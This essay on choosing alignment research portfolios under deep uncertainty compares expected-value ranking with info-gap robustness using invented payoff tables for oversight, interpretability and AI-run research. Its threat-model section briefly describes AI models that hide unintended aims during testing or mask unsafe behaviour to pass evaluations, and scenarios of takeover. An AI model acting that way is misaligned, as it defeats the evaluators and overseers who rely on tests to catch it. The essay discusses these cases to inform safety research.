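# Choosing Alignment Research Portfolios Without Trustworthy Probabilities Over Scenarios

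## The decision and why scenario probabilities are not trusted

AI alignment is the technical problem of making highly capable AI systems keep to objectives and behaviour that people can accept, even under attack or in situations unlike their training. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) stresses that this work is preventive, so researchers have to give grounds for believing that a system will not fail catastrophically, which takes far more than showing that it usually performs well. An agenda is one of several lines of alignment research that someone can fund as a unit, and a portfolio divides one budget among several agendas.

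Companies, governments and philanthropic funders all have to choose alignment research portfolios. A company that builds frontier models, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, divides its research staff and compute (the processing power that experiments need) among projects. A government programme divides public money through grants or its own institute. A philanthropic funder such as Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, chooses among projects that outside researchers propose. They all have to commit resources before anyone knows how AI will develop, because researchers take years to train and some projects take years to mature.

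Three agendas are enough to show the difficulty. Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they could not check without help. In one scheme, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In another, a weaker model that people trust helps them grade a stronger one.

Interpretability is the attempt to work out what a model is computing by examining its internal activity, without relying on its outputs. A mature version would let an auditor search for a deceptive plan inside the model.

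The third agenda is to have AI systems do alignment research by proposing ideas, running experiments and checking results. The supply of research then grows as the systems become more capable. The drawback is that people must rely on the kind of systems they have not yet learned to align.

### Takeoff and threat models

How much each agenda is worth depends on how AI develops. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, explains that writers measure takeoff speed differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the clock time from human-level AI to superintelligence. He calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months to years, and slow if it takes decades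 or more. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. The two measures can classify the same takeoff differently, because capabilities could leap ahead inside a laboratory before any of them reach the market.

The definitions reflect a disagreement about how AI progress would unfold. On the gradual view, AI speeds up AI research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, and outsiders can watch each step. On the rapid view, AI that automates most research sets off a feedback loop that compresses years of progress into months or weeks. Others expect hardware, data or missing theory to slow progress, so that a decade or more could pass between fully automated research and superintelligence. None of these views determines when AI will reach human level, since it could do so soon and still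 improve slowly afterwards.

A threat model is an account of how AI would cause a catastrophe. In one, a model acquires aims that its developers did not intend, hides them during testing and acts on them when it can get away with it. In another, no model deceives anybody, but firms and governments under competitive pressure gradually hand over decisions to AI until they cannot take them back. In a third, a small group uses perfectly obedient AI to seize power. A scenario combines a threat model with an account of how takeoff goes.

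An agenda that suits one scenario can be useless in another. If interpretability needs ten more years, it will come too late for a takeoff that starts in two years and lasts three months. But if takeoff is slow and models hide their aims, interpretability may be the only work that reveals them. Oversight that depends on a model's visible behaviour works well against honest mistakes but much less well against concealment. As Navaie points out, a model that masks unsafe behaviour during evaluation will pass, so the tester learns little from the pass. Using AI for alignment research requires a period when the systems are already good researchers but not yet dangerous. That period would last days in a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense, and could last a decade if bottlenecks persist. If the danger is a coup by people with obedient AI, none of the three agendas prevents it, and better alignment might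 even make the AI a more dependable tool for them.

### Risk, deep uncertainty and three kinds of error

If the decision maker knew how likely each scenario was, this would be an ordinary problem of risk. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. An insurer can estimate the probability of a fire from decades of records, but a lab that wonders whether takeoff will last weeks or decades has no earlier takeoffs to count. Deep uncertainty, a later and broader term, means that the parties do not know, or do not agree on, the right model or its probabilities.

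Even under what Knight called uncertainty, a forecaster can name a probability, such as 20 percent, and bet on it. When setting a budget, it is useful to know whether that number would stay about the same if the question were worded differently, someone else built the model, or another three months of news came in.

A planner can also be wrong about things other than probabilities. The decision can be written as a table with a row for each agenda and a column for each scenario. Each cell holds a payoff, the amount of good the agenda would do in that scenario, and the scenario's probability appears above its column.

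The scenario probabilities above the columns may be wrong, and most of the evidence below concerns them. The cells may be wrong too. Even if everyone knew that takeoff would be slow and that models would hide their aims, they could still misjudge how much interpretability would help. A pilot study of ten alignment papers gives some reason to worry about the cells. Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study (a deliberate attempt by outsiders to make the system fail) of its central claim. The sample is tiny and one person coded it, so the true share could be as high as about 28 percent. Even then, most claims about what alignment methods achieve would rest on the word of the people who developed them.

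Finally, the table may be missing a scenario. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that the present course of investment and improvement continues, and say that they do not work out a long stagnation in detail. Analysts can easily add a scenario they know they have left out, but an unsuspected omission is worse, because adjusting the existing probabilities gives no weight to a scenario that is not in the table.

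### What the forecasting record shows

Sarma and colleagues provide the fullest case against relying on scenario probabilities. Their paper reviews other people's forecasts and adds no new data. Language models drafted most of it under human direction, and people checked it. The most important figures come from two large surveys of AI researchers. In 2022, the median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", roughly machines that outperform people at every task, by 2060. In the 2023 survey, the median date had moved 13 years closer, to 2047.

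The wording of the question changed the answer even more. The 2023 survey also asked about the "full automation of labor", and the median answer was 2116, 69 years later than 2047. Sarma and colleagues explain part of the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but they also list the gap as a framing effect. To the extent that framing caused it, the respondents had no settled probability to report, and a planner who took either date as "what experts think" would be relying on a date that depends on how the question was worded.

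Experts also disagree widely about sharply defined events. In a 2025 survey that the RAND review cites, experts estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. A quarter of them put it at 81 percent, and another quarter put it at 30 percent.

Forecasters have no track record on artificial general intelligence (AGI, broadly AI that matches people across most valuable work), because its arrival is a one-time event that has not happened yet. Skill at forecasting short-term, well-defined questions may not carry over to AGI. In an older analysis of 95 predictions of AI's arrival, which Sarma and colleagues cite, experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had failed.

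Short-range forecasts can be checked against what happened, which offers a partial test. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Nearly everyone, including Todd, had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on geopolitical questions, had expected the least, along with the general public. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly expected slightly too much. A planner cannot correct for this bias by moving every date earlier, because some forecasts err in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025 in which AI reaches superintelligence during 2027, predicted progress that was too fast. When Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in February, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, progress on the measurable items was running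 at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to about 75 percent.

Forecasts also affect what they predict, a problem that better data would not remove. Predictions of early AGI attract money and talent and alert regulators, so they may hasten AGI or provoke a response that delays it. Unlike a fire insurer's estimates, which do not affect whether fires occur, a large funder's announcement that takeoff is near may change when takeoff comes. Sarma and colleagues compare this effect to Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the industry worked to meet.

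Their review still rates growth in compute, capital investment and the general shift towards earlier dates as robust signals. It gives its lowest rating to specific dates and forecasts of economic impact. A planner can therefore have good reason to take an early takeoff seriously without having good reason to assign it a particular probability, such as 15 or 50 percent.

### The forecasts of late 2026

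The latest forecasts have moved faster than the surveys did. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes regular revisions of its model. One milestone it forecasts is the "automated coder", reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

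In February, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) identified a weak point in the model behind such dates. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, builds on a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. One of the AI Futures model's 33 parameters governs whether that length grows faster than exponentially, and changing this parameter alone could shift the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. By August the AI Futures Project had added two other ways of estimating the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which gave the forecasters some confidence. Two of the forecasters, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, still moved their own dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model.

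In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speedup that large by November less than a 4 percent chance. They looked for the fault in the old model but reached no firm conclusion. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that a company would give up all its human researchers to have, will probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

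Tadepalli (2026) first endorsed the METR findings, then drew back in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. His main objection is that METR measured only how much AI speeds up AI research. Sceptics of a short takeoff mostly doubt the next step, from automated AI research to superiority in everything else, because it may need data from outside AI research. He also doubts the size of the speedup. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, a figure he had used in an earlier analysis, Anthropic ought to prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade for such models, their answers implied a factor of about 1.3. He argues that extra compute for experiments could explain much of the rest.

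Other forecasts also vary widely. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, after the same month's news, Christiano, who set out the gradual view of takeoff in 2018, now considers an AI takeover possible within six to twelve months. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports a median AGI date of 2050 from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts and superforecasters. The panel's question defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90 percent of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost. The panel answered in April and May, so its forecast may differ from the November ones partly because of the news available at the time rather than because of different judgement.

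These dates are also of limited use to someone dividing a budget. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, yet they publish their forecast together with a plea for one. A funder instead needs the probability of each scenario in a world where governments and companies may respond.

Forecasters have also studied dates more than any other part of a scenario. A portfolio depends just as much on the speed of takeoff and the threat model, for which there is less evidence. Sarma and colleagues cite a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured argument. Probabilities over threats could be more stable than forecasts of dates, but nothing in the record suggests that they are.

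There are two main proposals for choosing a portfolio in this position. One is to use the best available probabilities anyway and choose the portfolio with the highest expected value, which is the average of its payoffs across scenarios, weighted by their probabilities. The other is to set a minimum acceptable payoff and choose the portfolio that can tolerate the largest error in the best estimate while still reaching that minimum. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim formalized this kind of robustness in info-gap theory.

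## Setting out scenarios and agendas, and ranking by expected value

A planner starts with a payoff table, whichever decision rule they prefer. The table below uses invented numbers that are easy to check by hand.

### Building the payoff table

The planner first needs scenarios that exclude one another and cover the differences most likely to change the choice of portfolio. Three are enough here. In S1, takeoff is slow and models have faults that tests reveal. In S2, takeoff is also slow, but models hide bad aims. In S3, takeoff is fast because AI systems carry out AI research.

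Each payoff is the number of percentage points by which an agenda would lower the probability of catastrophe if it received the whole budget. If the chance of catastrophe in S1 is 30 percent without the budget and 20 percent when all of it goes to scalable oversight, the payoff of oversight in S1 is 10 points. A pessimist who put the two figures at 60 and 50 percent would enter the same payoff, because only the difference counts.

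| | S1: slow takeoff, visible faults | S2: slow takeoff, hidden bad aims | S3: fast takeoff through AI-run research | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| A: scalable oversight | 10 | 4 | 1 | 6.4 |
| B: interpretability | 4 | 9 | 3 | 5.3 |
| C: AI-run alignment research | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3.8 |

As before, oversight suits scenarios where a model's faults are visible, and interpretability those where its aims are hidden. AI-run alignment research has its highest payoff in S3, where human researchers cannot keep up. Real planners would disagree about every value in the table.

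The example also assumes that payoffs add up linearly, so half the budget produces half the effect, and progress on one agenda neither helps nor hinders another. An even split between oversight and interpretability therefore removes 7 points in S1, 6.5 in S2 and 2 in S3. No payoff in the example is negative, although real alignment work could do harm in some scenarios by speeding up AI capabilities.

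### Ranking the agendas

The expected value of oversight is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.4. The same calculation gives 5.3 for interpretability and 3.8 for AI-run alignment research.

Because the payoffs are changes in probability, spending everything on oversight lowers the overall chance of catastrophe by 6.4 percentage points if the planner's probabilities are right. This also means that one common reason to diversify doesn't apply. Investors diversify because losing half their savings would hurt them more than gaining the same sum would help. A funder who cares only about whether the catastrophe happens has no similar reason to accept a smaller expected reduction in risk to make the reductions more even across scenarios.

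With linear payoffs, the whole budget goes to oversight, because moving each percent of the budget from interpretability to oversight gains the same 0.011 points.

The result is sensitive to the probabilities. If the planner moves ten points of probability from S1 to S2, so that each has 0.4, oversight and interpretability tie at 5.8. Any further shift from S1 to S2 moves the entire budget to interpretability. Ten points is small compared with the gap of about 50 points between experts in the RAND review, who were judging a much more sharply defined event.

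### Diminishing returns

Linear payoffs are a fair approximation for a small donor, whose grant barely changes how much money an agenda has. A large lab or a government can fund most of a field, and its first million will usually do more good than its hundredth, because the best projects and most suitable researchers get money first.

A simple way to model this is to make the payoff proportional to the square root of spending. A quarter of the budget then buys half of an agenda's full effect. If a, b and c are the shares of oversight, interpretability and AI-run research, the planner chooses them to maximise

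6.4√a + 5.3√b + 3.8√c, where a + b + c = 1.

At the best division, an extra dollar does the same amount of good in all three agendas, since otherwise the planner could gain by moving money between them. An extra dollar for oversight adds an amount proportional to 6.4/√a, and the other two agendas follow the same pattern, so each agenda's share must be proportional to the square of its expected value. The squares are 40.96, 28.09 and 14.44, which give shares of about 49, 34 and 17 percent. This portfolio removes 9.1 points in expectation, compared with 6.4 if oversight gets everything.

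All three agendas now get money, even though the probabilities and the rule are the same as before. So an outsider who sees a lab divide its budget 49–34–17 cannot conclude that the lab distrusts its probabilities or has reasoned about robustness, because the lab may be maximising expected value with diminishing returns.

Mistakes in the probabilities also matter less. If S1 and S2 each have probability 0.4, the best shares become 41, 41 and 18 percent, but a planner who kept the old shares would lose less than half a percent of the attainable payoff. Even splitting the money into equal thirds, which requires no probabilities, would remove 8.9 points under the original probabilities. However, real returns may not follow a square root. An agenda that achieves little until it has a full team or a large computing cluster has increasing returns at first, which favours concentrating the money.

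### Coherence arguments

The most familiar defence of expected value rests on coherence arguments, which aim to show that people who choose any other way can end up worse off by their own standards. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) criticises such arguments and traces the Dutch book to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, and the money pump to Donald Davidson and colleagues.

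A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose a funder gives S1, S2 and S3 probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2. The funder should then think it fair to pay $50, $40 and $30 for three tickets, each of which pays $100 if its scenario comes true. The tickets cost $120 and only one of them can pay out, so the funder is certain to lose $20. Someone whose probabilities obey the standard axioms is safe from this kind of loss.

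A money pump exploits preferences instead. A funder who prefers oversight to interpretability, interpretability to AI-run research, and AI-run research to oversight would pay a small fee for each swap to a preferred agenda. After three swaps, the funder would have the original agenda and less money.

Philosophers use money pumps to defend the conditions of a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that a person's choices fit the maximisation of expected utility exactly when the person's preferences meet four conditions:

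- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of a third does not change their order.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

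Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage later derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences. He showed that anyone whose preferences meet his conditions chooses as if guided by a single set of probabilities. Savage's theorem is therefore the more direct challenge to a funder who says that no such probabilities exist.

Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that perfectly rational people have exact probabilities rather than ranges. In Elga's example, a person is offered two bets, one right after the other. The first loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it does not. The second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. Someone with a single probability of rain will take at least one, because the first is attractive below 60 percent and the second above 40 percent.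 Someone whose probability is a range from 10 to 80 percent may regard each bet as optional and refuse both, which gives up a sure $5.

A funder who considers grants one at a time could make the same mistake by rejecting two projects that would be certain to do good together. But not every rule for ranges of probability allows this mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports that other philosophers found a rule that forbids refusing both bets, and that Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. That rule has counterintuitive results in other cases. Elga also considered betting according to the midpoint of the range, here 45 percent. He objected that evidence too thin to justify an exact probability is also too thin to justify an exact price for a bet.

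The more general weakness of coherence arguments is that they assume completeness. A funder may be unable to rank oversight against interpretability, yet not be indifferent between them. An indifferent funder would prefer whichever option was slightly improved, but a funder with a gap in their preferences may stay just as undecided after a small sum is added to the oversight grant.

*There are no coherence theorems* examines whether a money pump can exploit such a gap in preferences. Suppose the funder trades an oversight grant for an interpretability grant, then trades that for a slightly smaller oversight grant. Each swap seems permissible, yet the funder ends up with less than at the start. The funder can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one already turned down. If the funder knows which trades are coming and has transitive preferences, this policy never requires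 a choice against those preferences. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives money-pump arguments for all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. Funders who accept gaps in their preferences can therefore resist all four arguments.

### Wald's complete class theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald gave another defence, which does not depend on a series of bets. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. An option is admissible if no other option dominates it.

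Suppose there is a fourth agenda with payoffs of 6, 5 and 1. None of the three original agendas dominates it, since oversight does worse in S2, and both interpretability and AI-run research do worse in S1. But an even split between oversight and interpretability has payoffs of 7, 6.5 and 2, which are better in every scenario. The split therefore has a higher expected value than the fourth agenda whatever the probabilities, so no planner who maximises expected value would fund the fourth agenda.

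Wald (1947) proved a general result of this kind in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*. A procedure is Bayes if it has the best expected result under some prior, meaning a set of probabilities held before seeing the evidence. Under certain conditions, for every procedure that is not Bayes, there is a Bayes procedure that does at least as well whatever the truth is. Under those conditions, a planner who ignores expected value either picks an option that some prior would have recommended or could switch to such an option without doing worse.

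*Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) explains that the theorems under which every admissible procedure is Bayes rely on strong assumptions of compactness and continuity. Roughly, the set of options must include its own limiting cases, and small changes must have small effects. Without these assumptions, some admissible procedures match no ordinary prior. The paper restores the link by allowing priors that give some possibilities an infinitesimal weight, which is greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. A planner with a few scenarios and a budget that can be split in any proportion doesn't need infinitesimal weights, because Wald's conditions hold.

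In the example, however, the theorem rules out very little. If S1, S2 and S3 have probabilities of about 0.34, 0.23 and 0.43, all three agendas have an expected value of about 4.7, and so does every mixture of them. Every way of spending the full budget on the three agendas is therefore admissible, and a single prior can justify any of them. A funder could choose a portfolio by a robustness rule, or by drawing lots, and still satisfy Wald's standard without believing that prior or having any reason to. The theorem also assumes that the planner can rank all the results within each scenario, so it cannot establish completeness for someone who doubts that assumption.

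### Averaging the doubt away

Defenders of expected value can reply that a funder who distrusts the probabilities can express that distrust as a probability too. Suppose two forecasters seem equally credible. One gives the three scenarios probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Averaging the two forecasts produces the 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the table. Oversight has an expected value of 7.9 and interpretability 4.9 under the first forecast, compared with 4.9 and 5.7 under the second. The averages are 6.4 and 5.3, the same as before.

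The results match because expected value is linear in the probabilities. For a single choice made now, a probability of 0.5 has the same effect whether it comes from firm evidence or from averaging forecasts that disagree. Uncertain cell values can be averaged too. If oversight in S1 is equally likely to be worth 4 points or 16, the planner enters 10. Averaging hides how much the planner could gain by waiting to learn which forecaster is right, but a fuller expected-value calculation can include that gain.

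Supporters add that numerical guesses have a good record. Superforecasters do clearly better than chance on geopolitical questions that look too uncertain for exact numbers. A planner who refuses to narrow the probabilities at all also cannot learn from evidence. If every probability of S3 from 0 to 1 remains open, updating each one on new evidence still leaves a range from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this problem as "belief inertia" and notes the statistician Peter Walley's answer that slightly narrower ranges can respond to evidence normally.

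DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, rejects the averaging step. The funder needs a reason for the weights given to the two forecasters, but the considerations that prevented a choice between the forecasts may also prevent the funder from weighing them. Intuitions about the weights can be systematically wrong in an unfamiliar field. Equal weights are not neutral either, because they depend on how the possibilities are divided. On the forecasting record, he replies that holding a range of probabilities is different from guessing at random, and that nobody has tested superforecasters on the far future.

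A planner can therefore always calculate an average. The disagreement is over whether the average contains information about the world or only about how the planner calculated it.

### Ellsberg's urn

The economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices that no single set of probabilities can explain. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, an urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, because they know the chance of red. Given a second choice between bets, they would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they know that 60 marbles are blue or yellow.

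Preferring red to blue implies that red is more probable than blue. Adding the chance of yellow to both cannot reverse the order, so "red or yellow" should be more probable than "blue or yellow", but the second preference requires the opposite. Averaging over every possible mixture of blue and yellow gives each colour a probability of one third, which would make people indifferent between the options in each pair.

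The urn is good evidence that many people treat known and unknown chances differently, although some experiments have found this to be less common than researchers usually assume. It is weaker evidence that they are right to do so. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that people apply a habit from ordinary life to the urn, because someone who offers a bet often knows more than they do. Such suspicion is consistent with assigning ordinary probabilities. It would also make sense for a funder, since grant applicants usually know more than the funder about the weaknesses of their proposals.

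The disagreement is easier to see with bets on two coins. One coin has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and nobody has tossed the other. Both get a probability of 0.5, although the evidence is much stronger for the first. Defenders of exact probabilities reply that the difference affects how the estimates change, since one more toss hardly moves the estimate for the tested coin but can move the other a great deal. This matters to a funder who will revise a portfolio later, but it gives no reason to prefer a bet on the tested coin today. If the funder thinks the stronger evidence is such a reason, expected value does not account for it.

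### Arbitrary priors

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents an argument by the philosopher Jake Chandler that treating all values of a quantity as equally likely cannot be neutral if the quantity can be described in two ways. If every value of X is equally likely, the values of 1/X are not. Climate scientists face a real case, because the time ice stays in a cloud is inversely related to the rate at which it falls. A funder with no evidence about how fast takeoff will be would face the same problem if they tried to stay neutral by treating all speeds as equally likely.

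Takeoff has the same problem. Suppose it will last between one and ten years, and the planner counts anything under two years as S3. If every duration is equally likely, S3 has a probability of 11 percent. But the planner could instead describe takeoff by its speed, the fraction of it completed per year, which runs from 0.1 to 1. If every speed is equally likely, S3 has a probability of 56 percent.

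Dividing the remaining probability between S1 and S2 in the same proportion as before gives the following expected values.

| Equally likely | Probability of S3 | A: oversight | B: interpretability | C: AI-run research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every duration | 11% | 7.0 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Every speed | 56% | 4.0 | 4.3 | 5.2 |

The whole budget goes to oversight in the first case and to AI-run research in the second, even though the planner has learned nothing new.

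One response is that a planner is never completely ignorant and should let evidence choose between duration and speed. That is sound advice where the evidence is good. Elga's position allows several exact probabilities to be reasonable on the same evidence, provided each person holds only one. A funder who backs oversight and another who backs AI-run research could then both be rational, but neither could show the other why the money should go to the agenda they chose.

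DiGiovanni admits that the ends of a range are arbitrary too, since nobody can say exactly why it should stop at one number and not a slightly higher one. But he thinks a range is still less arbitrary than a single number. In the example, a range of 11 to 56 percent for S3 would at least show the funder that the first choice depends on how the question was asked.

### An expected-value exercise on AI timelines

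*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* tries to compare AI scenarios by expected value. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published it as a rough research note on 22 January 2026. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, names its authors as Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor. They compare futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They compare these futures by leverage, meaning how much good a given effort would do in each, and leave aside how likely each date is.

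For work against AI takeover, they multiply the reduction in takeover risk by the value of the future if no takeover happens. To estimate that value, each author guessed four probabilities for each date: that the world avoids an extreme concentration of power, that it avoids other catastrophes, that people with good enough values have influence, and that later reflection and bargaining do not go badly wrong. The product of the four is a score from 0 (the value of a future under AI takeover) to 1 (the value of the best achievable future).

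| Estimates | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | 2035 divided by 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 1.29 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 | 1.54 |

Taylor and MacAskill differ about fivefold on the value of the 2027 future, mostly because Taylor put the chance that people with good enough values have influence at 57 percent and MacAskill put it at 16 percent. Their ratios of the 2035 future's value to the 2027 future's value are still close, because a factor that lowers the value at every date by a similar proportion cancels out. On Taylor's figures, someone should plan for 2027 if they could reduce takeover risk by at least 29 percent more in that scenario than in the 2035 one. On MacAskill's figures, the threshold is 54 percent.

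The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because MacAskill and Taylor used the same four-part model, and MacAskill credits Taylor with one of the arguments behind his numbers. They also warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put the 2027 future first. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the published 0.14. Correcting this would lower her ratio of 2035 to 2045 from 1.93 to about 1.75, but would not affect the comparison between 2027 and 2035.

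MacAskill and Taylor give different advice to researchers and funders. They think it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field well and can start at once would exceed the threshold and should focus on short timelines. If AI research is automated by 2027, skilled people will be scarcer than money, and projects could hardly spend tens of billions of dollars in time. They advise funders to look closer to 2035. By then, new organisations could be large enough to spend the money, and a slower takeoff might allow funders to pay for large amounts of AI labour while people can still control it. The payoff therefore depends on which resources the decision maker has, so a lab assigning its researchers may need a different table from a foundation making grants, even if they agree on every probability.

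A full expected value still requires probabilities for the dates. A funder who could reduce takeover risk equally in both futures, and who thought 2027 twice as likely as 2035, would put 2027 first on either author's figures. Delaney agrees that in theory people should weight their impact in each timeline by its likelihood. He adds that they should specialise, with staff at frontier AI companies concentrating on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all assign the same probabilities.

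The invented table treats a point of risk removed as equally valuable in every scenario, and Forethought's ratios could also be used to adjust for that. Forethought expects later automation to bring a slower takeoff, so a planner might let S3 stand for 2027 and the two slow scenarios, S1 and S2, for 2035. Multiplying the payoffs in S1 and S2 by 1.29 gives expected values of 8.2 for oversight, 6.7 for interpretability and 4.5 for AI-run research. Multiplying them by 1.54 gives 9.7, 7.8 and 5.1. The ranking stays the same with either ratio.

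Dividing every payoff in the table by five would not change the order either, so Taylor and MacAskill's large disagreement about the level of the payoffs has little effect on the ranking. It would matter a great deal to a funder who had set a minimum acceptable payoff, as info-gap theory requires, because an option that met the minimum on Taylor's scale could fall far short of it on MacAskill's.

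## Ranking by info-gap robustness

A planner can rank agendas by expected value without deciding how much risk reduction is enough. In info-gap theory that decision comes first.

Yakov Ben-Haim of the Technion in Haifa developed info-gap theory from his work on the reliability of mechanical structures. He defines an info-gap as the difference between what someone knows and what they would need to know to decide responsibly. Engineers ask how wrong their data and models can be before a design stops performing adequately, and Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision* extends the same question to medicine, finance and conservation.

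### The info-gap model

Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness* (2020) starts with a beam supported at each end. The engineers know how much bending the beam can bear and have an estimate of the load, but they do not know how far the true load may differ from that estimate.

Suppose the beam is 4 metres long, the estimated load is 100 newtons per metre, and the beam fails if its bending moment (a measure of how strongly the load bends it) exceeds 400 newton-metres. For an even load, the largest bending moment is the load times the square of the length, divided by eight. The estimated load produces 200 newton-metres, and a load of 200 newtons per metre would bring the beam to its limit. The beam's info-gap robustness is therefore 100 newtons per metre, the largest error in the estimate that it can tolerate without failing. A beam half as long could tolerate an error of 700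 newtons per metre, so the engineers can rank the two designs without giving any load a probability.

To use the method, a planner needs a model of outcomes, a requirement and a description of the uncertainty. The model gives the payoff R(q, u) of a decision q, such as a division of a budget, when the uncertain quantity has the value u. The requirement, r_c, is the lowest payoff the planner will accept. The description of the uncertainty is a family of sets, U(α), around the estimate of u. The number α, called the horizon of uncertainty, is how far the truth may lie from the estimate. (Ben-Haim's later papers use h for the same number.) When α is zero, the set contains only the estimate. Increasing α adds values further away without removing any.

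Nobody knows how large α must be for the set to contain the true value, or where in the set that value would lie. As Ben-Haim explains in *Info-Gap Economics* (2008), the sets therefore keep growing as α increases, and there is no worst case unless a definition sets a limit, such as the rule that a probability cannot exceed one.

The robustness of a decision is

α̂(q, r_c) = the largest α for which R(q, u) ≥ r_c for every u in U(α).

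To calculate a decision's robustness, the planner picks a horizon of uncertainty, finds the worst payoff within it and checks that payoff against the requirement, r_c. The planner then widens the horizon until the worst payoff falls to r_c. A decision that misses the requirement even when the estimate is correct has a robustness of zero.

Robust satisficing means choosing the decision with the largest α̂. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for meeting a minimum requirement instead of seeking the best result. Here the planner requires only a minimum payoff and chooses the decision that can tolerate the most error while still meeting it.

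### Robustness of the three agendas

In the invented example, the estimate is a probability of 0.5 for S1 (slow takeoff, visible faults), 0.3 for S2 (slow takeoff, hidden bad aims) and 0.2 for S3 (fast takeoff). The requirement is the smallest expected reduction in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points, that the planner will accept.

A simple way to define the sets is to let α be the share of probability that the planner may have assigned to the wrong scenarios. At α = 0.1, nine-tenths of the estimate stands and the remaining tenth can be assigned to any scenarios. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Hybrid Uncertainties*, likewise builds info-gap sets around an estimated probability distribution when engineers have some evidence about probabilities but do not fully trust it.

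For any agenda, the worst case puts the whole misplaced share on the scenario where that agenda does worst. If the agenda's expected value is E and its worst payoff is w, its expected payoff falls to (1 − α)E + αw. Setting this equal to the requirement and solving for α gives

α̂ = (E − r_c) / (E − w).

Scalable oversight has an expected value of 6.4 and a worst payoff of 1. With a requirement of 3.5, its robustness is 2.9 / 5.4, or 0.54. The same formula gives the other robustness values below. A robustness of 1 means the agenda meets the requirement whatever the probabilities are.

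| Requirement r_c | A: oversight | B: interpretability | C: AI-run research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0 |
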